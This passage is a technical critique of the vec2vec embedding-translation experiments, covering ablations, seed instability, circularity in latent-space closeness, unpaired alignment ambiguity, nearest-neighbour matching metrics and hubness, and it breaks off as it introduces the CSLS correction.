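One vec2vec experiment varied the number of embeddings from GTE, the model being translated, while using a million from GTR. With 10,000 GTE embeddings, the average cosine was 0.57, top-1 accuracy was 0.01 and the mean rank was 1,462 among 8,192 candidates. With 50,000, accuracy rose to 0.81 and the mean rank improved to 3.9. With 500,000, accuracy reached 0.92, the same as with a million. The average cosine barely changed over that last range, from 0.74 to 0.75.

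### Removing one component at a time

To find out which parts of the method matter, Jha and colleagues trained GTE-to-GTR translators with individual components removed. They again ranked the correct partner among 8,192 candidates, so chance would give a mean rank of about 4,096.

| Training | Average cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.75 | 0.91 | 2.6 |
| Without vector space preservation | 0.58 | 0.00 | 4,197 |
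| Without cycle consistency | 0.50 | 0.00 | 3,941 |
| Without the latent discriminators | 0.49 | 0.00 | 3,897 |
| Without vector space preservation or cycle consistency | 0.47 | 0.00 | 3,365 |
| Without tuning the hyperparameters | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4,012 |

Every reduced version of vec2vec failed almost completely at finding the partner, although the cosines stayed near 0.5. Cosine was also misleading for comparing these versions, because the one without vector space preservation had the highest cosine but the worst mean rank, while the one missing two losses had the lowest cosine but the best mean rank.

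Jha and colleagues conclude that each component appears to be critical, but the table has no row without the reconstruction loss or without the discriminators on the outputs. In the last row, tuning the hyperparameters (settings such as the weights of the losses) made the difference between 0.00 and 0.91. An attacker without any known pairs would need another way to tell a good setting from a bad one.

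A more serious problem is that training often fails even with every component in place. Jha and colleagues report that their final results rest on 25 fully trained models, ten of which are the main translators. The other fifteen match the number of additional experiments: five with CLIP, one with Qwen, five ablations and four with less data. So each ablation probably rests on one complete run, unless the count omits discarded attempts. If the full method succeeds only about a fifth of the time on unrelated models, as the seed study below suggests, all five ablation runs would fail about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) even if none of the removed components mattered. The worked example gives a separate reason to think the dot products matter, but without repeated runs the table is weak evidence for the other components.

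### Success depends on the starting point

A random seed determines a network's starting weights. Jha and colleagues trained fifteen translators from different seeds for a pair of models with the same backbone, and fifteen for a pair with different backbones. They trained each translator for ten epochs, or passes through the data, and counted a run as converged if its top-1 accuracy reached 80%.

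Of the 15 runs for each pair, 14 converged for the related models but only 3 for the unrelated models. The remaining run for the related models reached 72%. The paper labels both pairs as E5 to GTE, but that label fits only the related pair, because E5 and GTE share the BERT backbone. The success with related models is less impressive because E5 embeddings can already be matched to their GTE counterparts without any translation.

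If each start on the unrelated pair has a 20% chance of success, ten independent starts will produce at least one good translator 89% of the time. The 20% is a rough estimate from fifteen runs, and the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. Some of the failed runs might also have succeeded with longer training. Dar describes vec2vec as usually finding a near-perfect alignment but also as "expensive and unstable". Most of the fully trained models took one to seven days each, and the whole project used almost 176 days of GPU time.

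For the published results, Jha and colleagues selected "the best of multiple initializations", but the paper gives no criterion for "best". In the notes to their code, *Vec2Vec*, they warn that training is very unstable, especially across backbones, and that users may need to try several seeds, but they give no rule for choosing among them. In their seed study, they judged convergence by top-1 accuracy, which requires known pairs. On their project page, they also plot the cosine between translations and true targets during training, and note that vec2vec itself has no access to those targets.

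The researchers therefore had scores from paired examples and may have used them to pick the best runs. If so, the otherwise unsupervised method relied on supervision to select runs, and an attacker without paired examples could not repeat it exactly. The attacker might instead choose the run with the lowest losses, but the published results do not show that this run would be the most accurate.

Choosing the best of fifteen runs cannot explain the accuracy. A translator that had learned nothing would pick the right partner from 8,192 candidates about one time in 8,192, and even the best of fifteen such translators would have an accuracy close to zero. The successful runs therefore found a real correspondence between the models, although identifying those runs may have required some paired examples.

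### How close the latents are

One of Jha and colleagues' two illustrations of the common space is a pair of scatter plots for GTR and GTE, flattened to two dimensions. The two models' original embeddings form separate clouds, but the clouds nearly coincide when the latents are plotted instead. Clouds can overlap even when texts are matched wrongly, as in the three-word example, so the plots alone do not establish that the two models' latents for the same text are close.

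The other illustration compares matched pairs directly, using three heatmaps of cosines across pairs of models, all computed on the same 1,024 texts. They show the cosines between the original embeddings, the cosines between the latents, and the absolute difference between the two. For models with different backbones, the original cosines are near zero, but Jha and colleagues describe the latents of the same text as "incredibly close", written T(A₁(u)) ≈ T(A₂(v)) for the two embeddings u and v. This closeness is weaker evidence to the extent that the latent discriminators, which reward overlap between the two models, would have produced it anyway.

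## When closeness in a learned space is circular

The argument from close latents to a shared geometry runs as follows:

1. After training, two models' latents of the same text point in almost the same direction.
2. This would be unlikely if the models did not share a geometry.
3. So the models probably share a geometry.

The heatmaps published by Jha and colleagues support the first premise. They can't support the second, which is about what would happen with models that have no geometry in common. The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

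P(close latents | shared geometry) / P(close latents | no shared geometry)

Citing a score as evidence of a shared geometry is circular when the training or selection procedure would have produced that score even without one. Suppose training brought the latents together 95% of the time for models with a shared geometry and 90% of the time for models without one. Close latents would then multiply the odds of a shared geometry by only 1.06. If the second figure were 1%, the multiplier would be 95. Three constructions show how easily this circularity can arise.

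### A space in which everything is close

Let x stand for any embedding from model 1 and y for any embedding from model 2, all of length 1. Suppose the latent space has enough dimensions to place the x's, the y's and one further unit vector m at right angles to each other. Now define the latents as

x ↦ m + εx

y ↦ m + εy

where ε is a small number. The dot product of two such latents is m · m = 1, because the other terms vanish, and each latent has length √(1 + ε²). Their cosine is therefore

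cos = 1 / (1 + ε²)

At ε = 0.1, the cosine similarity between any text's latent in one model and any text's latent in the other is 0.990. Subtracting m and multiplying by 10 recovers each embedding exactly, so the latents have lost no information. Yet the two models need not have anything in common, since the construction would work just as well for a text model and a list of random vectors.

The right angles only simplify the arithmetic. If the x's and y's spanned the same directions, the cosine would be (1 + ε² x · y) / (1 + ε²), which can't fall below 0.98 at ε = 0.1. In the perpendicular version, subtracting each model's mean latent makes every cross-model cosine zero.

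Only some of vec2vec's losses would exclude this solution. The reconstruction loss would not, because it would be zero. The latent discriminators should, because model 1's latents vary along different directions from model 2's, and a network can learn to detect that. The difference shrinks with ε, however, so a real discriminator might fail to detect it when ε is small. The remaining losses apply to translations, so they depend on what the output adapter B₂ does with a latent from model 1. If B₂ uses only the directions that carry model 2's embeddings, it returns the zero vector for every text from model 1, which the output discriminators, cycle consistency and vector space preservation would all penalise.

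A more careful construction passes almost every test. Let g be an invertible map that gives model 1's cloud the same distribution as model 2's, whether or not it sends each text to the right place. Such maps generally exist for continuous clouds of the same dimension, although they can be very irregular. Let the latents be m + εg(x) for model 1 and m + εy for model 2. They have the same distribution, so the latent discriminators cannot separate them. B₂ removes m and the scaling to return g(x), which the output discriminators cannot distinguish from model 2's embeddings. B₁ does the same and then undoes g, so reconstruction and cycle consistency are perfect. Only vector space preservation can exclude this solution, because g will change the dot products if the clouds have different shapes. But that loss compares embeddings with their translations, not latents with each other, so no term in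 vec2vec's training penalises the latents of different texts for being close together.

It is unclear whether vec2vec's latents have a large offset of this kind. Jha and colleagues report cosines between latents of the same text, but no average for latents of different texts. The closeness of matched latents would be impressive if that average were near zero, but the offset would account for most of it if the average were 0.95.

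A model can learn to meet its training objective by hiding information in a faint signal. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied CycleGAN, an unpaired image translator that partly inspired vec2vec and uses the same kind of cycle consistency loss. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. Many different photographs fit the same map, yet a round trip from photograph to map and back lost almost no detail. In one case the system restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof was plain grey in the map.

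CycleGAN had stored the missing detail in the map as variations too faint to see. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction almost as much as any stronger noise did, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. The model had met the cycle consistency requirement without learning the correspondence it was meant to encourage. Adding noise would also work as a check on a learned latent. If noise vectors much shorter than the latents ruin the reconstruction, the information lies in a small component that barely affects the raw cosine.

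### Maps that fit any pairing

Another way to build a common space is to fit a map on known pairs. A linear map can fit even shuffled pairs perfectly when there are no more pairs than dimensions, as Kornblith and colleagues' result implies. Adding pairs reduces this overfitting only gradually.

Suppose we fit a linear map by least squares to n pairs of d-dimensional vectors, where the targets are random, have mean zero and bear no relation to the sources. Each coordinate of the targets is a list of n numbers. Least squares replaces it with the closest list that a linear map of the sources can produce. Those lists span only d of the n available dimensions, so the fitted values keep a share d/n of the targets' squared length on average. The average cosine between fitted values and targets is then about √(d/n). For 768-dimensional embeddings this gives:

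| Random pairs used for fitting | Average cosine on those pairs | Average cosine on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,536 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 7,680 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 76,800 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0 |

Restricting the map to rotations and reflections still leaves many free parameters. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528, about half as many as an unrestricted matrix, and the best rotation for 7,680 random pairs would score about 0.27 on those same pairs. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) use a similarly restricted map to join an image model with 768 dimensions to a text model with 384, and count 0.22 million free parameters, all fitted on pairs.

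The zeros in the last column depend on the targets having mean zero. If the mean is not zero, a map fitted to plenty of random pairs learns to output roughly the mean target. If the cosine between mismatched targets averages 0.70, the map would score close to 0.84 on new pairs, the same as the constant guess.

A high centred cosine on new pairs rules out memorisation, but it is still ambiguous if the map is flexible enough. A translator could reconstruct the text from model 1's embedding and then run model 2 on it. This would work perfectly between any two models as long as model 1's embedding determines the text, however differently the models arrange their spaces. Such reconstruction is plausible, since Elaasar and Lopes' attack recovered almost half of a set of short texts exactly. Its success would show that the two models keep the same information, which is a much weaker claim than that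 they share a geometry.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) makes a similar point about methods that test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. These methods learn a map between the network's internal vectors and the algorithm's variables. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can align any algorithm perfectly with any deep network. In the experiments, the alignment was almost perfect even for networks with random, untrained weights, and the fitted maps also worked on unseen test data. A held-out score can therefore reflect what the map has learned to compute as well as what the network contains.

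### Matching clouds without matching points

vec2vec can't memorise pairs because it never receives any. Its difficulty is that two unpaired clouds may not contain enough information to determine which point goes with which.

Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, call this the alignment problem. They give the example of a system that turns pictures of handbags into pictures of shoes in a matching style. Suppose it turned striped bags into checkerboard shoes and checkerboard bags into striped shoes, then reversed the swap when turning shoes back into bags. The output could still contain a realistic mix of shoes, and the system would still recover every original bag.

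Let h be a correct translator, h′ its inverse, and Π an invertible shuffle of the target space that leaves its distribution unchanged. Then Π ∘ h produces the same distribution as h, and h′ ∘ Π⁻¹ undoes it exactly. The adversarial and cycle consistency losses are therefore as low for the shuffled translator as for the correct one.

For a one-dimensional bell curve with mean μ, the map x ↦ 2μ − x is a shuffle of this kind. It flips the curve about its centre. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) uses the flip to illustrate how a system that should turn a handwritten 4 into a rotated 4 could produce a rotated 3 and still match the distribution of rotated digits. The paper cites earlier results, including Shrestha and Fu (2024), showing that such shuffles exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions.

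Vector space preservation would exclude many shuffles, because they change the dot products, but it doesn't exclude rotations. Suppose model 1's embeddings form a round Gaussian cloud (a bell curve in every direction) centred on zero, and model 2's embeddings are the same vectors after a rotation Q. The two models share a geometry perfectly, and Q is the correct translator. Applying any rotation R after Q produces the same cloud, preserves every dot product and is reversible, so each of vec2vec's losses is the same for RQ as for Q. If R is random, the average cosine between a translation and its true target is about zero.

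If the cloud of embeddings were offset from the origin, this failure could go unnoticed. Suppose mismatched pairs have an average cosine similarity of 0.70. A translator that mapped the mean correctly but rotated everything else at random would satisfy every loss and score 0.70.

When the centred cloud is stretched by a different amount along each axis, most rotations change it. But flipping any axis still leaves it unchanged, so in 768 dimensions 2⁷⁶⁸, or about 10²³¹, translators satisfy every loss, and only one of them is correct.

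Balestriero and LeCun prove a related result for embeddings that have mean zero and equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction. No statistic based only on the means and covariances of unpaired samples can identify the rotation between two such models. If the models do differ by a rotation in k dimensions, k known pairs whose embeddings span the space are enough to determine it. They add that finer structure in the data can reveal the rotation without pairs.

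Training may not find the wrong solutions even when they exist. Galanti and colleagues think that unpaired translation works in practice because the correct map tends to be the simplest one that matches the distributions. Swapping individual points of similar density would require a very irregular map, and near-perfect symmetries are rare in natural data. They illustrate this with two parallel line segments, made up of the points (t, 0.5) and (t, 2), with t spread evenly between 0 and 1. Infinitely many maps carry one segment onto the other with the right distribution, but a network with only two hidden units can express just two of them, one that keeps t and one that replaces it with 1 − t.

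Their explanation implies that the network must be large enough to match the target distribution but too small to represent complicated shuffles as well. This differs from the usual practice in supervised learning, where extra depth does less harm. The explanation also implies that a successful translator reflects the network's bias toward simple maps as well as the data.

Extra information can remove the ambiguity. Shrestha and Fu match several labelled subsets at once, an approach that *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) develops further. For text embeddings, one could match news reports to news reports and recipes to recipes. A shuffle then has to preserve each subset's distribution, which becomes less likely as the subsets grow more numerous and diverse. Shrestha and colleagues show that a single known pair can be enough if the correct map is sparse, meaning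 that each input coordinate affects only some output coordinates, in a suitable pattern. This assumption probably fails for embedding models, because a typical rotation makes every output coordinate depend on every input coordinate.

### What a high cosine shows in four designs

A high cosine is stronger or weaker evidence depending on how the researchers fitted the map and which texts they scored. The table applies to cases where they centred the vectors and measured the cosine in the target model's own space, which rules out an offset or a learned latent space as the explanation for the score.

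| Design | What a high centred cosine shows |
|---|---|
| Paired training, scored on the training pairs | Almost nothing, unless the pairs greatly outnumber the dimensions |
| Paired training, scored on held-out pairs | A real relation between the models, which amounts to shared distances only if the map is close to a rotation |
| Unpaired training with a flexible map | The shapes of the two clouds contain information about which texts match |
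| Unpaired training with a map restricted to rotations | The same, and distances within the two models largely agree |

The satellite experiments of Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues (2026), in *DuoJEPA*, are a good example of scoring on held-out pairs. They trained one network on optical images and another on radar images of the same places, together with translators between them. They then fitted a rotation to 8,000 pairs of the networks' embeddings and tested it on 4,000 other places. The true partner was among the ten nearest candidates about 83% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs and 0.25% by chance, so the rotation clearly captured a real correspondence between the two spaces.

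But the two networks had trained together, so the translation objective could reshape both. As a control, Gokmen and colleagues trained the networks separately. A rotation then found the partner 7% of the time in one direction and 11% in the other, compared with about 70% for jointly trained networks after the same number of steps. Joint training therefore seems to have created most of the relation. The evidence is a single control run, which also differed in the weight of another loss. Even so, it shows that held-out pairs only guard against overfitting by the map and can't show whether the models became similar because they were trained to be.

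The same control shows why the type of map matters. For the separately trained networks, an ordinary linear map found the partner 32% and 28% of the time. Averaged over the two directions, this was three or four times the rate for a rotation, so those networks apparently shared more information than geometry.

Unpaired training and held-out testing with pairs test different things, so the first isn't simply an improvement on the second. In the example of the round Gaussian cloud, a rotation fitted to enough known pairs would score 1 on new pairs, correctly showing that the models share a geometry. Unpaired training would fail because the cloud is too symmetric. Failure without pairs is therefore no evidence against a shared geometry. Success shows that the clouds' shapes are distinctive as well as similar. The Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis requires that distinctiveness, but ordinary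 universality does not.

### Selecting runs with paired scores

An unpaired method can still benefit from information in pairs if researchers use pairs to choose among training runs or settings, as Jha and colleagues may have done. Picking the best of fifteen runs can't explain vec2vec's accuracy, but such a choice can matter a lot if training has already narrowed the possibilities to a few candidates.

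In Galanti and colleagues' line-segment example, unpaired training leaves two possible maps, and one known pair is almost always enough to tell them apart. A researcher who trained several networks and kept the one that scored best on known pairs would report a perfect translator, but those pairs would have supplied the information that the unpaired data lacked.

If vec2vec's failed runs ended with losses as low as those of its successful runs, then any use of paired scores to choose among runs helped identify the mapping there too.

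Other methods have made this choice without pairs. *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (2018) notes that an earlier word-translation system used a round-trip measure to validate its solutions and select its settings. Dar groups each model's embeddings into clusters, tries 30 times to match one model's clusters to the other's, and keeps the matching that makes the similarities between clusters agree best. If the embeddings have a true symmetry, neither measure can distinguish the correct solution from its symmetric alternatives.

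Neuroscientists call a closely related fault double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines it as using the same data to choose what to analyse and to analyse it. Brain scans produce far more measurements than can be reported, so researchers often pick a region that responds strongly and then test its response. If they use the same data for both steps, the random noise that helps make a region look strongest also inflates the result.

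A simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, illustrates the effect. It selected a region because it appeared to respond more to condition A than to condition D. In the same data, the region also appeared to respond differently to A and B (p < 0.01), although the true difference was set to zero. The false difference disappeared when the region was defined using independent data.

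A researcher who picks the best vec2vec run using a set of texts and reports its accuracy on the same texts is, strictly speaking, double dipping. The inflation is probably negligible, because the gap between successful and failed runs is much larger than sampling noise over thousands of texts.

The circularity is more direct when the evidence is closeness in the latent space. Selection in the brain scans favours high values by accident, but vec2vec uses latent discriminators specifically to push the two models' latents into the same region. The researchers then observe that the latents are close. Testing on new texts doesn't fix this, because a large offset would appear in their latents too.

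### What vec2vec's results do establish

The best evidence for vec2vec avoids most of these objections. In their main results tables, Jha and colleagues score translations in the target model's space, and they show latent closeness only in figures. Training can move both models' latents towards each other, but it cannot move the target embeddings, which are fixed in advance. The target's own offset can still raise the average cosine, but it doesn't help a translator pick the right text.

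Vec2vec trained without pairs, so it could not have memorised the correct matches. Yet its successful runs ranked the right partner first for most evaluation texts. The argument's second premise is much more plausible if it refers to correct matches instead of close latents, because a translator between unrelated spaces would find the right partner only by chance.

The alignment problem strengthens this evidence. If the embeddings had formed Gaussian clouds, vec2vec's losses could not have distinguished the correct translator from an enormous number of wrong ones. Its success therefore implies that the two models' clouds share structure beyond their means and covariances, such as the arrangement of clusters.

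Because the translator can bend a space, this agreement may not extend to distances. It may also reflect something other than meaning. For example, both models could arrange texts partly by length or by how common their words are, and a translator could use those patterns to narrow down the candidates.

### The missing control

Training the same system on spaces that are unrelated by design would test the second premise directly. Closeness between the latents of real models would be evidence of shared geometry if the latents of the unrelated spaces stayed far apart under the same training, but not if they came out just as close.

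A map fitted on pairs is simple to test with controls. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a shift and a rotation to map a language model's representations of claims in other languages onto those of English claims. Its controls each break exactly one assumption while keeping the data and fitting procedure the same. One control pairs each non-English claim with a random English one before fitting the rotation. Another replaces the fitted rotation with a random one.

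A control for vec2vec has to alter the spaces themselves. Shuffling the pairs before training would have no effect, because vec2vec doesn't train on pairs. Shuffling them during scoring, as permutation tests do, gives a baseline for mismatched texts but leaves the training unchanged.

Researchers could replace model 2 with a fixed rule that assigns each text its own random vector, drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as model 2's embeddings. Each text would still have a partner, so they could compute every score as usual. The offset and the uneven spread would remain, but no relation between texts would survive. Top-1 accuracy should fall to chance. The latent cosine might fall or stay high, and the size of any drop would show how much of the original score depended on the shared structure.

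A second option is to use real embeddings of something else, such as protein sequences, and assign partners arbitrarily. Unlike random vectors, these would have the clusters and other irregularities found in trained models. Either version would need as many random seeds and as much tuning as the real experiment. Otherwise a low score might only mean that training had failed, as it did in 12 of the 15 runs between unrelated models.

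Nobody appears to have published this control for vec2vec. The closest work is on model stitching, in which researchers feed one network's internal vectors through a small learned layer into the later layers of another and check whether the combination still performs its task. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched networks trained for entirely different tasks, on different kinds of data, into networks trained to recognise images. They even succeeded with clustered random noise. Presumably the learned layer only had to send each cluster to a region that the second network assigns to one class.

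*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes this failure to the fact that standard stitching does not check which changes to the input leave each model's representation unchanged. Two models can therefore rely on different cues and still produce compatible vectors. The result shows that a learned map can make unrelated representations look compatible, but it may not carry over to vec2vec, because vec2vec is trained without labels that match clusters to classes.

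Similar controls exist in neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and colleagues ran widely used analyses on noise known to contain none of the effects in question, and the analyses produced false effects. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that circular reasoning affected more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade, and recommends testing each proposed discovery against a model that already includes the known facts. For closeness in a latent space, such a model would include the offset, the covariance and the training objective, but no correspondence between the texts.

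The failed runs of vec2vec could provide an easier check. They used real embeddings and the same losses as the successful runs but did not match the texts reliably. If their latents were also "incredibly close", closeness would not even distinguish working translators from failed ones.

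## What nearest-neighbour matching tests, and when it is harder

An average cosine score uses only the matched pairs. In a matching test, researchers also compare each translation with the embeddings of other texts and check whether the correct text's embedding is closest.

Let yᵢ be the translator's output for text i and xⱼ the target model's own embedding of text j, with N texts in the candidate set. The rank of the correct partner is one plus the number of wrong candidates closer to the output:

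rᵢ = 1 + (number of j ≠ i with cos(yᵢ, xⱼ) > cos(yᵢ, xᵢ))

Researchers usually summarise the ranks in one of three ways:

top-1 accuracy = share of texts with rᵢ = 1

recall at k = share of texts with rᵢ ≤ k

mean rank = (r₁ + … + r_N) / N

A translator that orders the N candidates at random has, on average, a top-1 accuracy of 1/N, a top-k accuracy of k/N and a mean rank of (N + 1)/2. Ties need to be broken at random, because the formula above would otherwise rank every partner first for a translator that gave all candidates the same score.

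The nearest candidate is the one with the highest cosine, arg maxⱼ cos(yᵢ, xⱼ). The paper by Jha and colleagues has arg min instead, which would select the farthest candidate. Its formula for mean cosine similarity also averages 1 − cos, which would give a perfect translator a score of 0. Both are evidently misprints, because the text beside them gives 1 as the ideal value.

### A high average with no correct matches

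In this invented example, the rows are a translator's outputs for five texts and the columns are the target embeddings of the same texts.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Output 2 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Output 3 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Output 4 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
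| Output 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The diagonal averages 0.90, but top-1 accuracy is 0 because outputs 1 to 4 are closest to target 5 and output 5 is closest to target 4. The correct target ranks second for four texts and third for the other, so recall at 2 is 0.8 and the mean rank is 2.2, compared with chance values of 0.4 and 3. Vectors with these cosines exist, for example when every pair of targets has a cosine of 0.86.

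*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) notes that top-1 accuracy also depends on the direction of the search. Searching the table by column matches targets 1, 2 and 3 to their own outputs, so the accuracy in that direction is 0.6.

*TowerBridge* (2026), a paper on models that embed both images and text, measures the margin, which is an output's score with its correct partner minus its highest score with any other candidate. Nearest-neighbour matching picks the correct partner exactly when the margin is positive. In the table, every margin is −0.01 or −0.02, so every output is matched to the wrong candidate. The average cosine doesn't show this because it includes only the scores for correct pairs.

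Correct matching doesn't guarantee a high cosine either. For example, a translator could be perfect except that it adds the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to all the candidates, to every output. The dot products with the candidates don't change, but each output's length grows from 1 to √10, so the matched cosine falls from 1 to 0.32. Every output is still nearest to its correct match.

A high cosine guarantees a match if the candidates are far enough apart. If no two candidates have a cosine above ρ, an output is certain to be closest to its partner when its cosine with that partner is above √((1 + ρ)/2), because the angle between the two is then less than half the angle between any two candidates. This threshold is 0.92 for ρ = 0.70 and 0.975 for ρ = 0.90. A large collection will usually contain some texts with a cosine above 0.90, so the threshold is higher still. The guarantee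 applies to each text separately, so a high average cosine does not ensure that every text is matched correctly.

### Constant guesses and shared offsets

Guessing the same vector for every text can give a high average cosine, but it ranks the candidates in the same order each time. Each candidate is the correct partner of exactly one text, so the correct partners' ranks are 1, 2, …, N, once each. The top-1 accuracy is therefore 1/N and the mean rank is (N + 1)/2, the same as chance.

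An offset also distorts rankings less than it distorts cosines. As before, write a candidate as xⱼ = m + aⱼ and an output as y = m + b. Then

y · xⱼ = ‖m‖² + m · b + m · aⱼ + b · aⱼ

The terms ‖m‖² and m · b are the same for every candidate, so they don't affect the order. The term m · aⱼ does vary between candidates, but it doesn't depend on the text being translated. Since xⱼ has length 1,

m · aⱼ = (1 − ‖m‖² − ‖aⱼ‖²) / 2

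This favours candidates close to the mean. If all the deviations aⱼ have the same length, the effect is the same for every candidate and the offset cancels completely.

If the lengths differ, moving the outputs towards the mean can make matching worse. Halving every b halves b · aⱼ but leaves the bonus unchanged, so central candidates are chosen more often. As shown earlier, the same change can raise the average raw cosine, so the cosine score can improve while matching gets worse.

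Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, found a similar conflict in CLIP, whose image and text embeddings have different means. CLIP can classify an image by finding the class name with the closest embedding. The researchers shifted images and class names towards each other along g, the mean image vector minus the mean text vector. For an image p, a class name t and a shift of strength α, the new dot product is

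(p − αg) · (t + αg) = p · t + α p · g − α g · t − α²‖g‖²

For a given image, only the terms p · t and −α g · t differ between classes, and the second favours the same classes whatever the image shows. Across ten datasets, increasing α steadily shrank the gap between the means, but accuracy eventually fell. At α = 0.5, classes with a larger −g · t tended to receive more predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.74.

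### How close the best wrong candidate comes

Suppose that N candidates point in random directions in d dimensions. The cosine c between an output and any one of them has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, and for any t > 0 the average of e^(tc) is at most e^(t²/2d). The exponential of the largest cosine cannot exceed the sum of all N exponentials, so

e^(t · E[max c]) ≤ E[e^(t · max c)] ≤ N e^(t²/2d)

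Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max c] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2d

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2d ln N), where it equals

√(2 ln N / d)

For 8,192 candidates in 768 dimensions, the bound is 0.15. A correct partner with a cosine of 0.3 is about eight standard deviations above the average wrong candidate, and the chance that any wrong candidate has a higher cosine is less than one in a hundred billion. A cosine of 0.3 is an angle of about 73 degrees, so a translation can point in a very different direction from its target and still be closer to it than to any other candidate. A billion candidates would raise the bound only to 0.23.

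In such a space, matching is much easier than reaching a high cosine. The calculation applies to centred vectors. If mismatched pairs average 0.70 before centring, a centred cosine of 0.3 corresponds to a raw cosine of 0.79 under the earlier conversion formula. A translator with that score could find nearly every partner, while the constant guess has a higher raw cosine, 0.84, but finds only one partner in 8,192.

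Real embeddings vary much more along some directions than others. Their effective dimension d can be defined so that 1/√d equals the standard deviation of cosines between unrelated texts after centring. If d is 50 instead of 768, the upper bound on the average highest cosine among the 8,191 wrong candidates rises to 0.60. The bounds are a little loose, and the actual averages are about 0.14 for 768 dimensions and 0.51 for 50. With d at 50, about 130 wrong candidates would score above 0.3, so a true partner with a cosine of 0.3 would almost never be the nearest neighbour.

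### Candidates that resemble each other

Matching is easy when the candidates are random directions, because no wrong candidate resembles the right one. It is harder in real collections because they contain near-duplicates. *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (Yang and Feng, 2026) converts embeddings between versions of a model that embeds satellite data for 10-metre squares of land. One converter reached an average cosine of 0.962 on new sites but a top-1 accuracy of only 0.280 among 1,278 candidates. The candidates came from five sites, so many of the squares presumably looked alike.

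How much information a translator must preserve to pass also depends on the candidates. If it preserves only a text's topic, and the 8,192 candidates are split evenly among 100 topics, the best it can do is pick at random from the 82 or so candidates on the right topic, which gives an accuracy of about 1.2%. Matching is harder than a cosine test in this sense, because one coarse feature can produce a high average cosine without being enough to identify a text in a large, varied set.

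Picking the right text out of 8,192 candidates requires little information. Each yes-or-no feature that splits the candidates evenly halves the number remaining, so thirteen independent features of this kind would identify every text (2¹³ = 8,192). An embedding that allows an attacker to reconstruct whole sentences contains far more information than that. Perfect top-1 accuracy therefore doesn't show that a translator has preserved everything in the embedding, or that the two models agree on distances.

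Researchers can make the test harder by choosing candidates on the same topic and of similar length. A translator that conveys only topic would then score no better than chance. Top-1 accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of candidates and how similar they were.

### Hubs

In the five-text example, target 5 is the nearest candidate for four of the five outputs. Researchers call a vector like this a hub. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The counts always average k, but they can vary widely from point to point. They simulated 10,000 points from a bell curve in every direction and set k to 5. In three dimensions the counts were almost symmetric, with a skewness of 0.12. In 100 dimensions the skewness was 19.2, because a few points were among the nearest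 neighbours of a very large number of others.

The hubs were the points near the mean. The squared distance to a point, averaged over the rest of the data, is a constant plus ‖aⱼ‖², so a central point is closer on average to the other points. Radovanović and colleagues prove that for normally distributed data this advantage grows with the number of dimensions, once that number is large enough. In 50 real datasets, hubness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with an estimate of the number of dimensions the data actually occupy, and 0.62 with the nominal number. Real data are usually clustered, and hubs tended to lie near the centres of their clusters.

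Strong hubs did not appear, however, with cosine distance on normally distributed data centred on zero, probably because scaling every vector to length 1 removes the differences in distance from the mean. Centring embeddings before matching might reduce hubs for the same reason, although clusters can still produce them. *GICDM* (2026) found pronounced hubness in every image and audio embedding space it examined, including recent ones.

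Translating vectors from one space to another can make hubs worse. Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, fitted a linear map from English to Italian word embeddings using 5,000 known pairs. For each of 1,500 other English words, they then listed the 20 nearest of 200,000 Italian candidates. When they used the true Italian vectors as queries, no candidate appeared in more than 11 lists. With the translated vectors, the maximum was 57, or 40 when they fitted the map with a penalty on large weights. The search returned one hub, the date 11/09/2002, as the translation of "backwardness".

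Dinu and colleagues do not settle the cause. It may be partly that a least-squares map pulls its predictions toward the average, which would give the bonus for central candidates more weight. They reduced the problem by reversing the search, taking the candidate for which the query ranked highest instead of the candidate closest to the query. This raised accuracy from 30.3% to 37.7%.

Hubs, which *TowerBridge* defines as the 5% of items that come up most often in searches, also account for many errors in CLIP. When one of OpenAI's CLIP models was used to find photographs from captions, 41.2% of the wrong answers were hubs. Top-1 accuracy can therefore be low even when two models share a good deal of structure, because a few hubs are returned in place of the right answers.

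### Correcting the scores for hubs

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, introduced a correction called cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS:

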